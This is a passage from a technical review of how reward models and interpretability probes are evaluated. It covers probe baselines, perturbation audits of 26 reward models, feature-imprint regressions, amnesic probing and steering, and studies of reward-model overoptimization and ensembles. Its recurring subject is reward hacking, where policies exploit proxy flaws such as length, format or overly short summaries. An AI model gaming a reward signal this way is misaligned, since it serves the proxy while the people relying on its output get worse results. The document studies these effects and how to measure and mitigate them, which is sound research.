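The cause was the early-stopping option used in the neural network's training. Training minimized log loss, but this option kept the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy. Accuracy doesn't distinguish a prediction of 55% from one of 95%, so the confidence-only probe often stopped while its probabilities were still poor. To isolate the effect, Liang and colleagues trained every probe for 100 epochs, or passes through the data, and selected two checkpoints from each run. Selecting by accuracy gave 50 false gains in 120 comparisons,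 and selecting by log loss gave none. For the confidence-only probe, the selected checkpoint came at epoch 18 on average with accuracy and epoch 56 with log loss. In a separate implementation that selected by accuracy, even replacing the routing signals with random noise gave 80 false gains in 120 comparisons.

A common control, randomly reassigning routing signals between images, didn't solve the problem. Across four descriptions of the outputs, real routing appeared to beat shuffled routing in 308 of 1,920 comparisons with selection by accuracy, and in 27 with selection by log loss.

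The repaired comparison had no false gains, but it was insensitive. When the researchers added a real routing signal that lowered log loss by about 0.005, the comparison missed it in all 20 trials in each of two settings. A conditional permutation test found it in 11 of 20 trials in one setting and 10 of 20 in the other. This test reassigns routing signals mainly between images with similar outputs, which preserves the correlation between routing and outputs that an ordinary shuffle destroys. It repeats the entire fitting procedure on 79 such reassignments and calculates the same kind of p-value as the dead salmon test. On the artificial labels, it gave false positives in 59 of 3,840 comparisons.

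On the real labels, the conditional test found repeated evidence of extra information in 12 of 176 combinations of classifier family, probe and output description, all involving the same type of classifier. Real routing did not consistently beat random noise of the same size in any of the 12, though a signal can be real without passing that extra test. The test's validity depends on a good statistical model of which routing signals go with which outputs. Eight of the 12 findings held up with two alternative models. Doubling the number of steps in the reassignment procedure changed one of the eight decisions the researchers checked, so individual results near the cut-off are fragile.

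### What training produced and what the network uses

If a probe does better on a trained network than on copies with random weights, training made the property easier to read. If the copies keep the trained embeddings, the difference comes from what the layers above them learned. That is part of claim 4, but the network may still not use the property. For example, Pythia's upper layers might make coordinates easier to read only because they group names that occur in similar texts, such as the names of French towns, without any later computation depending on latitude.

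A network can also rely on information even when a probe for it doesn't perform better than the null. If a classifier changes its answer whenever a sentence contains "not", it uses that word, but a probe could detect the word about as well in a random network. Random networks don't help with the first half of claim 4 either, because training can make a correlate of deception, such as a verbal habit, easier to read along with deception itself. To find out which one a probe responds to, or whether the network uses either, researchers have to change the input or the activations and measure the effect.

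## Experiments that alter the input or the activations

Suppose the more accurate response is also the longer one in 98% of a dataset's pairs, and labelers pick the more accurate response 80% of the time regardless of length. A reward model that scores responses by accuracy will match the labelers' choices on 80% of new pairs, while one that scores them only by length will match on 78.8%. The two models would disagree on about ten pairs in a test set of 500, so held-out accuracy can barely distinguish them.

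Changing the input can easily distinguish a reward model that scores accuracy from one that scores length, even if the two features are correlated in the data, because the researcher decides which feature changes. For example, the researcher can pad a response with empty sentences, which raises only the length model's score, or replace a correct date with a wrong one of the same length, which lowers only the accuracy model's score.

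Changing the input tests the first half of claim 4. Changing a network's activations and then running its remaining layers tests the second.

### Testing for a drop in confidence

Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Auditor*, altered the comparisons in a benchmark and tested whether reward models became less confident in the preferred response. Let $M_i$ be the Bradley–Terry probability that a reward model gives to the preferred response in pair $i$, and $M_i'$ the probability after the change. From the drops $\Delta M_i=M_i-M_i'$ they compute an effect size and a test statistic:

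$$\hat e=\frac{\overline{\Delta M}}{\mathrm{sd}(\Delta M)},\qquad \hat t=\hat e\sqrt N.$$

If confidence falls by 4 percentage points on average over 100 pairs, and the drops have a standard deviation of 20 points, then $\hat e$ is 0.2 and $\hat t$ is 2.

If the change made no systematic difference, the original and altered probabilities would be interchangeable, and each drop would be as likely to be negative as positive. The researchers therefore repeatedly flip the sign of each drop at random and recompute $\hat t$. They get the p-value from the rank of the real $\hat t$ among the results, as in the comparison with random networks. With only five pairs, one can list all 32 possible sign patterns. If confidence fell in all five, just one pattern gives a statistic as large as the observed one, so the exact p-value is 1/32, or about 0.03. The method doesn't require the drops to be normally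 distributed, and for many of the reward models they were not.

A reward model fails if the p-value is below the chosen level and $\hat e$ exceeds a tolerance margin $m$. The margin is meant to keep a model from failing over drops too small to matter, but $\hat e$ doesn't measure the drop in percentage points. If pairs lose 1 point on average, with a standard deviation of 1 point, $\hat e$ is 1, five times its value in the example with a 4-point drop. The rule also compares the margin with an estimate, which may be far from the true effect size. In the 4-point example, the 95% interval for the true effect size runs from about 0 to 0.4, so a failure at a margin of 0.1 wouldn't establish that the true effect size exceeds 0.1.

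The audit tests each reward model on ten kinds of change, so it needs a correction for multiple testing. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of rejections that are wrong. It sorts the $L$ p-values, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$th smallest is at most $\alpha k/L$, and rejects the hypotheses with the $k$ smallest p-values. Suppose the four smallest of ten p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.012 and 0.03, and the rest are above 0.2. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the first four thresholds are 0.005, 0.01, 0.015 and 0.02, so the procedure rejects three hypotheses.

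Zang and colleagues divide each test's threshold by the estimated probability that its null hypothesis is true. If this estimate is 0.5 for the test with a p-value of 0.03, its threshold doubles to 0.04 and the test becomes a fourth discovery. The method finds more real effects when they cluster in one group of tests. But its guarantee is weak for so few tests. With ten tests and a 5% target, their proven upper bound on the false discovery rate is at least 39%, even in the most favorable case.

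### An audit of 26 reward models

The researchers applied the ten changes to the RM-Bench benchmark. Five add noise to the prompt and five rewrite the responses. This table shows the number of significant drops in their results for ordinary chat.

| Change | Reward models with a significant drop, out of 26 |
|---|---|
| Prompt: quotation marks for emphasis | 2 |
| Prompt: extra spaces around punctuation | 3 |
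| Prompt: a random username at the end | 12 |
| Prompt: a random web link at the end | 13 |
| Prompt: typing errors | 11 |
| Response: synonyms | 20 |
| Response: longer and more detailed | 4 |
| Response: Markdown layout | 9 |
| Response: translation | 22 |
| Response: translation, more detail and Markdown | 11 |

Four reward models had no significant drop. Fifteen had at least one significant drop under each kind of change, although the number in the paper's text is 21.

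Zang and colleagues conclude that rewriting responses is a greater risk than adding noise to the prompt. Rewriting caused a significant drop in 66 of 130 tests, compared with 41 of 130 for prompt noise. Synonyms and translation account for the whole difference. The other three kinds of rewriting caused such a drop in 24 of 78 tests (31%), about the same rate as prompt noise. The researchers suggest that reward models may rely on matching words instead of understanding them.

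In their own examples, the rewrites also change the accuracy of the responses, which may explain the fall in confidence. One original response calls a Danish dish "roast beef" and then describes making it from pork belly. The version with synonyms calls it roasted pork belly, which removes the mistake. If labelers had rejected the original because of the mistake, a good reward model should become less confident after the rewrite. In another example, the original response correctly works out that the twenty-third day of a month is a Tuesday, but the longer version gives Wednesday. A fall in confidence after such changes is not evidence of a fault in the reward model.

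A reward model may be right to lose confidence when responses are translated, even if the translation is accurate. Someone who asks a question in English and gets two answers in Chinese may care much less which one is better, so the true preference rate could move towards 50%. Asking people to compare the translated responses would show whether it does. If they still chose the original winner as often as before, the reward model's loss of confidence would be an error.

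The changes to prompts are easier to interpret, because a random username has no bearing on which answer is better. About half of the reward models became less confident when one was added to the prompt, which is good evidence that their scores depend on something irrelevant. Passing the tests is weaker evidence of quality. The calibrated length-only model would pass all five prompt tests, because its scores don't depend on the prompt.

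The tests of response style have a similar gap. In the method's notation, each response in a pair has an altered version. If a reward model adds two points for any Markdown layout and both altered responses use Markdown, the bonuses cancel and the model's confidence stays the same. To measure the bonus, a researcher has to change only one response.

The test is also one-sided, so it never counts a rise in confidence as a failure. For claim 4, a rise matters as much as a fall, though Zang and colleagues argue that a rise is not a risk that needs mitigation. On RM-Bench's safety-refuse subset, putting emphasis marks around the prompt caused a large and consistent rise in one reward model's confidence (an effect size of −1.319, where a negative value means a rise). That model passed the test even though its confidence evidently depends on punctuation.

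Reward models appeared far more robust on technical material, with significant drops in confidence in 28 of 260 tests on mathematics and 16 of 260 on code, compared with 107 of 260 on chat. Zang and colleagues attribute this to the objective nature of these domains. A reward model can also pass because its confidence was low to begin with. One that gives every pair 50% before and after the change has an average drop of zero, so the results are hard to interpret without the starting confidence.

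### From the audit to trained policies

Zang and colleagues also tested whether a poor audit result predicts poor training. They picked five reward models with low risk on the chat subset and five with high risk, and used each to train two policies from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. One policy trained on ordinary prompts and the other on noisy prompts, with instructions that led it to respond in the altered styles. GPT-4o then compared the two policies' responses on 100 prompts, under instructions to ignore style, format and language.

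Across ten reward models, the Spearman (rank) correlation between a model's risk and the win rate of its noise-trained policy was −0.881. A correlation this strong would be very unlikely if risk and win rate were unrelated, so the result is some evidence that the audit measures something that matters in training.

The experiment is less informative about reward models with intermediate risk scores. Suppose every low-risk model led to a higher win rate than every high-risk one, but risk predicted nothing within either group. The expected correlation would still be −0.76, because the gap between the groups accounts for most of the variation in ranks. Chance ordering within the groups would produce a correlation of −0.88 or stronger about one time in ten. The experiment therefore supports distinguishing very low risk from very high risk, but it hardly tests whether a model with an intermediate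 score is better than one with a slightly worse score.

The researchers also compare risk with accuracy as a predictor of the win rate. Across the same ten models, the change in accuracy after the alterations had a correlation of only −0.261 with the win rate (p = 0.47). But they had chosen these models for their extreme risk scores, which favors risk over any other predictor. A fair comparison would choose reward models at random, or choose half of them for extreme changes in accuracy.

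Each win rate is relative to a policy trained with the same reward model on clean prompts, so a reward model that produces two equally bad policies would score 50%. The win rate measures how much the noise hurts training, not how good the resulting policy is. The researchers also trained on the chat prompts they had used for the audit, so the correlation might be weaker on new prompts.

### Which features a reward model rewards

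A more direct approach is to estimate how many points each feature is worth. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, did this for a small reward model from OpenAssistant and the version that preceded its training on Anthropic's comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 Turbo labeled the texts for 19 features. Two were intended (helpfulness and harmlessness), and 17 were what the researchers call spoilers, such as eloquence and positive sentiment. They then fitted the regression

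$$r(t_i)=\alpha_i+\sum_{\tau}\beta_\tau\,t_i(\tau)+\varepsilon_i,$$

where $t_i(\tau)$ is 1 if the text has feature $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. The constant $\alpha_i$ belongs to the prompt, so it absorbs the arbitrary zero level that comparisons can't determine. Revel and colleagues call $\beta_\tau$ the feature's imprint.

The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 before training on the comparisons to 2.09 afterwards, and that of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Under Bradley–Terry, a lead of 2.09 points means that a harmless response would beat an otherwise identical harmful one 89% of the time, while the 0.81-point lead from eloquence would give a 69% win rate.

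The regression compares existing texts that differ in harmlessness, holding the other 18 labels constant. Nobody changed the texts, so this is not an intervention. If harmless texts also tend to have a trait that GPT-4 Turbo didn't label, such as a characteristic opening phrase, the imprint of harmlessness includes that phrase's effect on the reward.

Revel and colleagues also found that the reward model scored the rejected text higher in 26% of the dataset's pairs, even though it had trained on them. In 8% of all pairs, the earlier version had ranked the texts correctly but the trained one did not. Some of these apparent errors probably come from doubtful labels. GPT-4 Turbo rated the two texts as equally helpful and harmless in 73% of pairs. In the rest, its choice matched the human one in 86% of the pairs that both versions ranked correctly, but in only 34% of those that both ranked incorrectly.

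The researchers had another language model, Mistral 7B, rewrite a random 1% of the pairs in a different tone. They analyzed the pairs whose labels for helpfulness and harmlessness stayed the same. The reward model agreed with human choices 71% of the time on rewritten text, compared with 74% on the whole dataset. If none of the roughly 1,608 rewritten pairs were excluded, sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

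Of the five features examined, only sentiment had a significant effect. The odds that a correct ranking became wrong rose by a factor of 1.13 when the preferred text became less positive, and by a factor of 1.12 when the rejected text became more positive. These effects are small. If 10% of correct rankings would have become wrong anyway, a factor of 1.13 raises this to 11.2%.

Any rewrite changes more than the intended feature. A language model asked to lengthen a response may also fix its spelling and smooth its phrasing. *RATE* (Reber et al., 2024) corrects for this by rewriting each text twice. The language model rewrites a short response as a long one, then rewrites the long one as a short one, and the researcher compares the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original. Suppose the original scores 1.0, the long rewrite 3.0 and the short rewrite 2.2. Comparing the long rewrite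 with the original puts the effect of length at 2.0 points. Comparing the two rewrites puts it at 0.8, because both contain the model's other changes and the 1.2 points those add cancel. The correction fails if the model introduces errors when it lengthens a text but not when it shortens one, as in the Tuesday example.

### Information a network holds and information it uses

A probe can read a property from activations that have no influence on the output. For example, a network's last layer might have two activations, one for sentiment and one for tense, with an output that depends only on the sentiment activation. A probe for tense will be perfectly accurate, but changing the tense activation won't change the output.

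Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) tested whether trained networks encode properties that their task does not require. They trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using training sets built so that a grammatical property such as tense could not help. Probes still recovered the property. Much of this information came from pretrained word embeddings, but in artificial tasks probes recovered a property with accuracy well above chance even when it varied as pure noise.

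Elazar and colleagues (2021) introduced amnesic probing to test use directly. They remove a property from a network's activations and measure how its behavior changes. To remove it, they fit a linear probe with weights $w$ and subtract the part of each activation vector that lies along $w$:

$$h'=h-\frac{w\cdot h}{\|w\|^2}\,w.$$

If $w=(0.6,0.8)$ and $h=(2,1)$, then $w\cdot h=2$ and the new vector is $h-2w=(0.8,-0.6)$, for which the probe's score equals its intercept. A new probe may still predict the property from another direction, so the procedure repeats until no linear probe does better than guessing. The edited activations then go through the rest of the network.

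When applied to BERT, the method showed that probe accuracy is a poor guide to how much the model relies on a property. Removing part-of-speech information greatly reduced BERT's ability to predict words, but removing information about phrase boundaries had almost no effect, even though probes could identify the boundaries accurately.

A change in behavior after removal can still be misleading, because the probe's direction may carry other information. Suppose the network stores property $z$ in one activation and property $u$ in another, and its output uses only $u$. If $z$ and $u$ are correlated in the data, a probe for $z$ may put weight on both, say $w=(0.8,0.6)$. Removing this direction turns the activations $(z,u)$ into

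$$(0.36z-0.48u,\ \ 0.64u-0.48z).$$

The output now receives $0.64u-0.48z$ instead of $u$, so its behavior changes. A researcher might wrongly conclude that the network had used $z$.

Elazar and colleagues used two controls for such damage. They removed the same number of random directions to measure the harm from losing that many dimensions. They also gave the network the true value of the removed property and retrained its later layers. If performance recovers, the missing property can account for the loss; otherwise, the removal probably destroyed something else. Random directions alone aren't a sufficient control in the example with $z$ and $u$, since the probe's direction was selected for being informative about both.

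Removing a property can also fail to reveal that the network uses it. The procedure removes only the information a linear probe can detect, and later layers may recover the rest through nonlinear computation. So unchanged behavior is strong evidence against use only if a more flexible probe also fails to predict the property from the edited activations.

### An attempt to correct missed medical hazards

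A high-scoring probe could be used to push the activations toward the right answer. Basu and colleagues tried this on the 400 medical cases for which their best probe had an AUROC of 0.982. In its written answers, the language model itself, Qwen 2.5 7B, flagged only 65 of the 144 hazards (45% sensitivity) and raised a false alarm on 40 of the 256 harmless cases.

They describe this as a 53-point gap between the model's knowledge and its actions. Subtracting a sensitivity from an AUROC isn't meaningful because they are different quantities, but a fairer calculation gives a similar gap. If the probe's scores were normally distributed with equal spread in both classes, it would detect about 97% of hazards at Qwen's false-alarm rate.

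The real gap is probably smaller. The researchers classified the answers by searching for keywords about emergencies and urgency, which missed answers that recommended action in other words. A refined search raised Qwen's measured sensitivity to 73%. The hazards also included 21 privacy cases, which an answer could handle sensibly without mentioning an emergency. Some of the probe's advantage may also come from its training on the physicians' labels, which fitted it to their definition of a hazard.

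Basu and colleagues tried four kinds of intervention on two models to correct the missed hazards. Steerling-8B passes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts that a user can turn up or down. For Qwen, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents activations as combinations of many features, and raised the 20 features most associated with hazards. They also added the average difference between activations for caught and missed hazards, in separate experiments at layer 22 and at layer 23, the probe's best layer. The table includes the random controls.

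| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling: hazard concepts off | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: random concepts off | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: hazard features raised | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: layer 22 difference, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: layer 23 difference, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
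| Qwen: random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |
| Qwen: layer 23 difference, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The intervention corrected 17 of 85 missed hazards, but turning off random concepts as a control corrected more. Most of the corrections therefore seem to come from disturbing the model rather than from anything specific to hazards. Without the controls, the result might have looked like a modest success.

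The strongest intervention at layer 23 did best, correcting a net 15 hazards. This would raise sensitivity only from 45% to 56%, and 76% of the missed hazards remained. The figure may be optimistic, because the researchers calculated the direction from the same 144 hazards they tested it on and had no random control at strength 10. Their comparison of the methods covers only hazards. An intervention that made Qwen use urgent language in every case would also correct missed hazards, but it would cause more false alarms in harmless cases.

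The results show that these interventions don't reliably repair the errors, but they are much weaker evidence that Qwen doesn't use the information the probe reads. The probe read the average of the activations over all input tokens, while the pushes at layers 22 and 23 changed only the last position, so later layers could still use the unchanged activations at the other positions. The direction used at layer 23 also had a cosine similarity of only 0.50 with the direction separating hazards from harmless cases, so much of the push was in other directions.

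The sparse autoencoder edits had no effect at all, which is harder to interpret. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated, but an edit that never reached the text-generation step would produce the same zeros. A positive control, such as an edit so large that it must garble the output, would rule out the second explanation.

### Two pathways to the same output

Redundancy inside a network can hide a real cause. Suppose a message either mentions chest pain ($X=1$) or doesn't ($X=0$), and two components, $A$ and $B$, each copy $X$. The network raises an alarm when either is on:

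$$Y=A\ \text{or}\ B.$$

If a researcher removes $A$ by setting it to 0, $Y$ still equals $X$ because $B$ takes over. Removing $B$ alone also has no effect. Removing both stops the alarm from ever sounding, so the single removals don't show that neither component matters.

Testing each pathway by itself misleads in the opposite way. If the researcher keeps $A$ and removes everything else, the output is right for every message, so "$Y$ copies $A$" looks like a complete explanation. The same test supports "$Y$ copies $B$" equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls such cases overdetermined, meaning that each of several causes is enough to produce the same behavior. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help to choose between these two, because they are equally simple.

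Setting one component while leaving the other alone tells the explanations apart.

| Message | Intervention | Actual $Y$ | "$Y$ copies $A$" | "$Y$ copies $B$" | "$A$ or $B$" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X=1$ | set $A=0$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $X=1$ | set $B=0$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $X=0$ | set $A=1$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $X=0$ | set $B=1$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each single-pathway explanation fails two of the four tests. Only "$A$ or $B$" passes them all.

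Researchers often run this kind of test as an interchange intervention. They save a component's activation from one input, insert it while the network processes another, and check whether an explanation predicts the output. If they always swap $A$ and $B$ together, all three explanations are right every time. If they swap one component at a time and include swaps between identical messages, which change nothing, each single-pathway explanation is right in six cases out of eight (75%), even though it leaves out half of the mechanism.

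This kind of redundancy hides the effect of removing a component but not of adding one, since turning on $A$ alone sets off the alarm. It therefore doesn't explain why raising hazard features in Qwen had no effect. For that, later layers would have to respond only when several signals agree. If an alarm needs at least two of three identical components to be on, turning on one does nothing when the others are off.

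A successful addition can also mislead. Suppose the network has another component $C$ that would raise the alarm if switched on, but $C$ is off for every real message. Setting $C=1$ changes the output, even though $C$ plays no part in how the network handles real messages. *The Dead Salmons* cites work in which edits to activations produced misleading explanations by switching on alternative pathways. A researcher can guard against this by restricting interventions to values that the component takes on real inputs, which is one advantage of interchange interventions.

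Interventions on single components can miss a mechanism. In the network that needs two of three components, turning off any one of them when all are on also leaves the output unchanged, so none of the three appears to matter. Only changing two at once reveals the mechanism. A researcher who doesn't know which components work together would have to test 4,950 pairs among 100 components and 161,700 groups of three. The network's response to one kind of intervention doesn't show which of these tests will be informative.

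## Experiments in which the true reward is known

An audit covers only the alterations its designers thought of. Selecting responses by score, or training a policy to raise its score, searches much more widely and turns up whatever the reward model overrates, including kinds of response nobody anticipated. To measure this overrating, researchers need a true reward to compare with the model's scores, but collecting enough human judgments is expensive. Several groups have therefore run experiments in which they define the true reward themselves.

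### How selection changes the distribution

Suppose a reward model overrates one kind of bad response, which makes up 0.1% of the policy's output. About 0.2% of held-out pairs contain such a response, so getting all of those pairs wrong lowers the model's accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. A test set of 500 pairs contains one such pair on average, and 37% of test sets that size contain none.

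Now suppose these bad responses score higher than all others. Best-of-1,000 selection returns one whenever at least one turns up among the 1,000 candidates, which has probability

$$1-0.999^{1000}\approx 0.63.$$

Where the error falls in the ranking matters as much as how often it occurs. If another 1% of the policy's responses are good and score even higher, best-of-1,000 returns a bad response for fewer than one prompt in 20,000. Held-out accuracy would be almost the same in both cases.

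A simple bound connects the two error rates. Let $e(y)\ge 0$ be the size of the reward model's error on response $y$, $\pi_0$ the distribution of responses on which the developer tested it, and $\pi$ the distribution in use. Then

$$E_{\pi}[e]=\sum_y \pi_0(y)\,\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\,e(y)\ \le\ \max_y\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\times E_{\pi_0}[e].$$

The error rate in use is at most the held-out error rate times the largest ratio of any response's probability in use to its probability in the held-out distribution. Under best-of-$n$ selection this ratio is at most $n$, because one of the $n$ draws has to produce the response. With 10 candidates, the bound on the share of bad responses is 1%, almost exactly the true figure, but with 1,000 candidates it is 100%, which is uninformative.

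Reinforcement learning has no such fixed limit. The standard objective penalizes moving away from the starting policy with weight $\tau$, and its optimal policy multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{r/\tau}$ and rescales. If the bad responses score 5 and everything else scores 0, they make up 13% of the output at $\tau=1$ and 96% at $\tau=0.5$. If training leads the policy to produce a response that the starting policy never would, the ratio is infinite and the held-out error gives no bound.

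Researchers usually measure the shift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio over the new policy's responses. For best-of-$n$ selection the standard formula is

$$\mathrm{KL}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n},$$

or 5.9 for 1,000 candidates. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, describe the formula as an upper bound. If a prompt has only one possible response, for example, the true divergence is zero for every $n$. A policy that wrote nothing but the bad responses would have a divergence of $\log 1{,}000$, or 6.9. A limit of 7 on the KL divergence would therefore allow it.

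### A gold model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treated the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. The researchers used 90,000 of those labels to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score, which they had shifted and scaled so that the starting policy averaged zero and the scores had unit variance.

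The gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising, a pattern called overoptimization. Gao and colleagues define distance as $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ and fit one curve for each method. The peaks in this table were found by setting the derivative of each curve to zero.

| | Best-of-$n$ | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score | $d(\alpha-\beta d)$ | $d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$ |
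| Distance at the peak | $\alpha/2\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ |
| Gold score at the peak | $\alpha^2/4\beta$ | $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ |
| Distance at which the whole gain is gone | $\alpha/\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta}$ |

For example, with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, the best-of-$n$ curve peaks at a distance of 2.5, or a KL divergence of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 candidates. Losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion candidates. Best-of-$n$ selection therefore moves past its peak only slowly as $n$ grows, whereas reinforcement learning can cover large distances by running longer.

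Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data with up to 1,000 candidates, and it then accurately predicted the gold scores with up to 60,000. This was an unusually good test of the formula. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right near the starting policy, because its slope there is infinite.

In both formulas, $\beta$ fell smoothly as the proxy got larger. In the reinforcement learning formula, one value of $\alpha$ fitted every proxy size. With $\alpha=1$ in that formula, lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 7.4 to 20 and raises the gold score there from 1.36 to 1.79. More training data also raised gold scores and reduced overoptimization, but the coefficients showed no clear trend as the amount of data grew. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training on 2,000 comparisons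 for four passes left the validation loss at 0.684, close to the 0.693 from predicting 50% every time, while a single pass over 8,000 comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

The simplest kind of random error in the proxy can't explain why the gold score falls. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Among responses with a proxy score $s$ above average, the expected gold score is above average by

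$$s\times\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

If the variances are equal, half of any gain in proxy score is also a gain in gold score. The gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score but never falls. Noise with heavier tails could make it fall, because the highest proxy scores would mostly come from extreme errors on responses of ordinary quality. The gold score could also fall because the relationship between the two scores changes as the policy changes. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Gao and colleagues expect failures of this kind to account for most of $\beta$.

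They also varied the policy's size and the penalty on KL divergence. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The penalty had the same effect as stopping training early and did not improve the gold score at any given divergence, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

Retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons as the policy moves should raise the final gold score. If the policy covers the same distance $d$ in $k$ stages, with a new reward model for each, the formula implies a gain of $\beta d\log k$ over a single stage. Going from one stage to two adds $0.69\beta d$, but going from four to five adds only $0.22\beta d$. The calculation assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the same at every stage, and Gao and colleagues left testing it to later work.

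### Later experiments

*Direct Preference Optimization* and related methods, which don't use a separate reward model, can overoptimize too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold score and found that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve fitted them well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, the shape of the best-of-$n$ curve, fitted about as well, so the results support a rise and fall in the gold score but don't show which formula describes it.

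The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across alignment methods and model sizes. Two experiments from autumn 2026 give more detail.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied the effect of data, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean law. They derive a limit from a simplified model in which the rewards of different responses are independent normal draws with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $M$ is the number of comparisons, $K$ the limit on the KL divergence and $p$ the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt, the average gain in true reward is at most

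$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The second term arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the best of $m$ normal draws is on average no more than $\sqrt{2\log m}$ standard deviations above the mean. With $p=1$, a 500-fold increase in comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, raises the ceiling set by the data by only 37%, from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations.

To test this, the researchers used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score over values of $n$ up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variance in these peaks, compared with 57% for a straight line in $M$. This is good evidence of strongly diminishing returns to data. It doesn't establish the square root for this proxy, because a line in $\log M$ fit almost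 as well (99.0%), and slightly better when the labels were noisy. The two functions are nearly linearly related over this range (squared correlation about 0.998), so ten data points can hardly distinguish them. With noiseless labels, tests on the larger proxies did favor the square root.

The theory explains why gains level off but not why they turn into losses. Its proof uses a proxy that gives each response the best possible estimate of its reward from the comparisons. With such a proxy, the expected true reward always equals the expected proxy score, so more optimization can't lower the expected true reward. Real proxies lack this property. They also generalize from one response to another, which the assumption of independent rewards allows only through $p$.

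In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested judges, which are language models that say in words which of two responses is better instead of giving scores. They trained policies to write stories by repeatedly generating pairs of stories from the current policy and updating it on a judge's verdicts. A separate gold judge with 32 billion parameters rated the results on the Elo scale, a rescaled version of Bradley–Terry scores. Judges that reasoned in writing before giving a verdict were more accurate on held-out pairs, but the policies trained on their verdicts were usually worse.

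Policies trained by reasoning judges also tended to lose more of their gains. Over eight matched settings, they fell an average of 130 points from their peak by the end of training, compared with 60 for policies trained by the other judges. In one case, a policy reached 803 points and then dropped to 501, below the 542 points of a policy whose judge had received no training for the task. A developer who looked only at the final score would have concluded that training the judge was useless, even though the peak score suggested that it had helped.

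In this study, weakening the penalty for moving away from the starting policy raised the peak gold rating from 357 points with the strongest penalty to 1,122 with the weakest. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that a penalty works like early stopping, since stopping before the peak misses gains still available from the judge.

### Ensembles under optimization

If several reward models make different mistakes, a response that one of them scores too high may not be scored too high by the rest. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested this with ensembles of five models that had the same training data and base model and differed only in random seed. The paper compared three ways to combine the scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus $\lambda$ times the variance.

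Suppose five models give one response scores of 3, 3, 3, 3 and 8, and all five give a second response a score of 3.5. The first response has the higher mean, 4 against 3.5, but its minimum is 3 and its penalized score with $\lambda=0.5$ is 2, so the other two rules choose the second response.

The gold model had 7 billion parameters, and in some runs a random 25% of its labels were flipped to imitate disagreement among annotators. With 44-million-parameter proxies and up to 12,500 candidate responses, ensembles raised the final gold score above that of single models by about 30% when labels were clean and by up to about 75% when they were noisy. With noisy labels, averaging the ensemble's scores still led to overoptimization, but taking the minimum or penalizing variance did not. Under reinforcement learning, those two rules reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only with a small KL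 penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold score.

Random label flips are a favorable test for ensembles because they don't depend on a response's content, so they don't push every member towards the same wrong preference. If labelers favor a familiar format, however, every model trained on their choices can learn the same bias.

Eisenstein and colleagues found errors of this kind with human comparisons. They pretrained five language models that differed only in the seed and made five reward models from each. The 25 reward models had nearly the same held-out accuracy, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 points on every task. Yet on dialogue and on one summarization task, two reward models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best. Ensembles that mixed pretraining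 seeds beat those that varied only the later training, and both beat single models. The ensembles did not prevent errors that all their members shared. Policies trained for factual summaries wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote too much, and those trained for helpfulness overused formulaic layouts.

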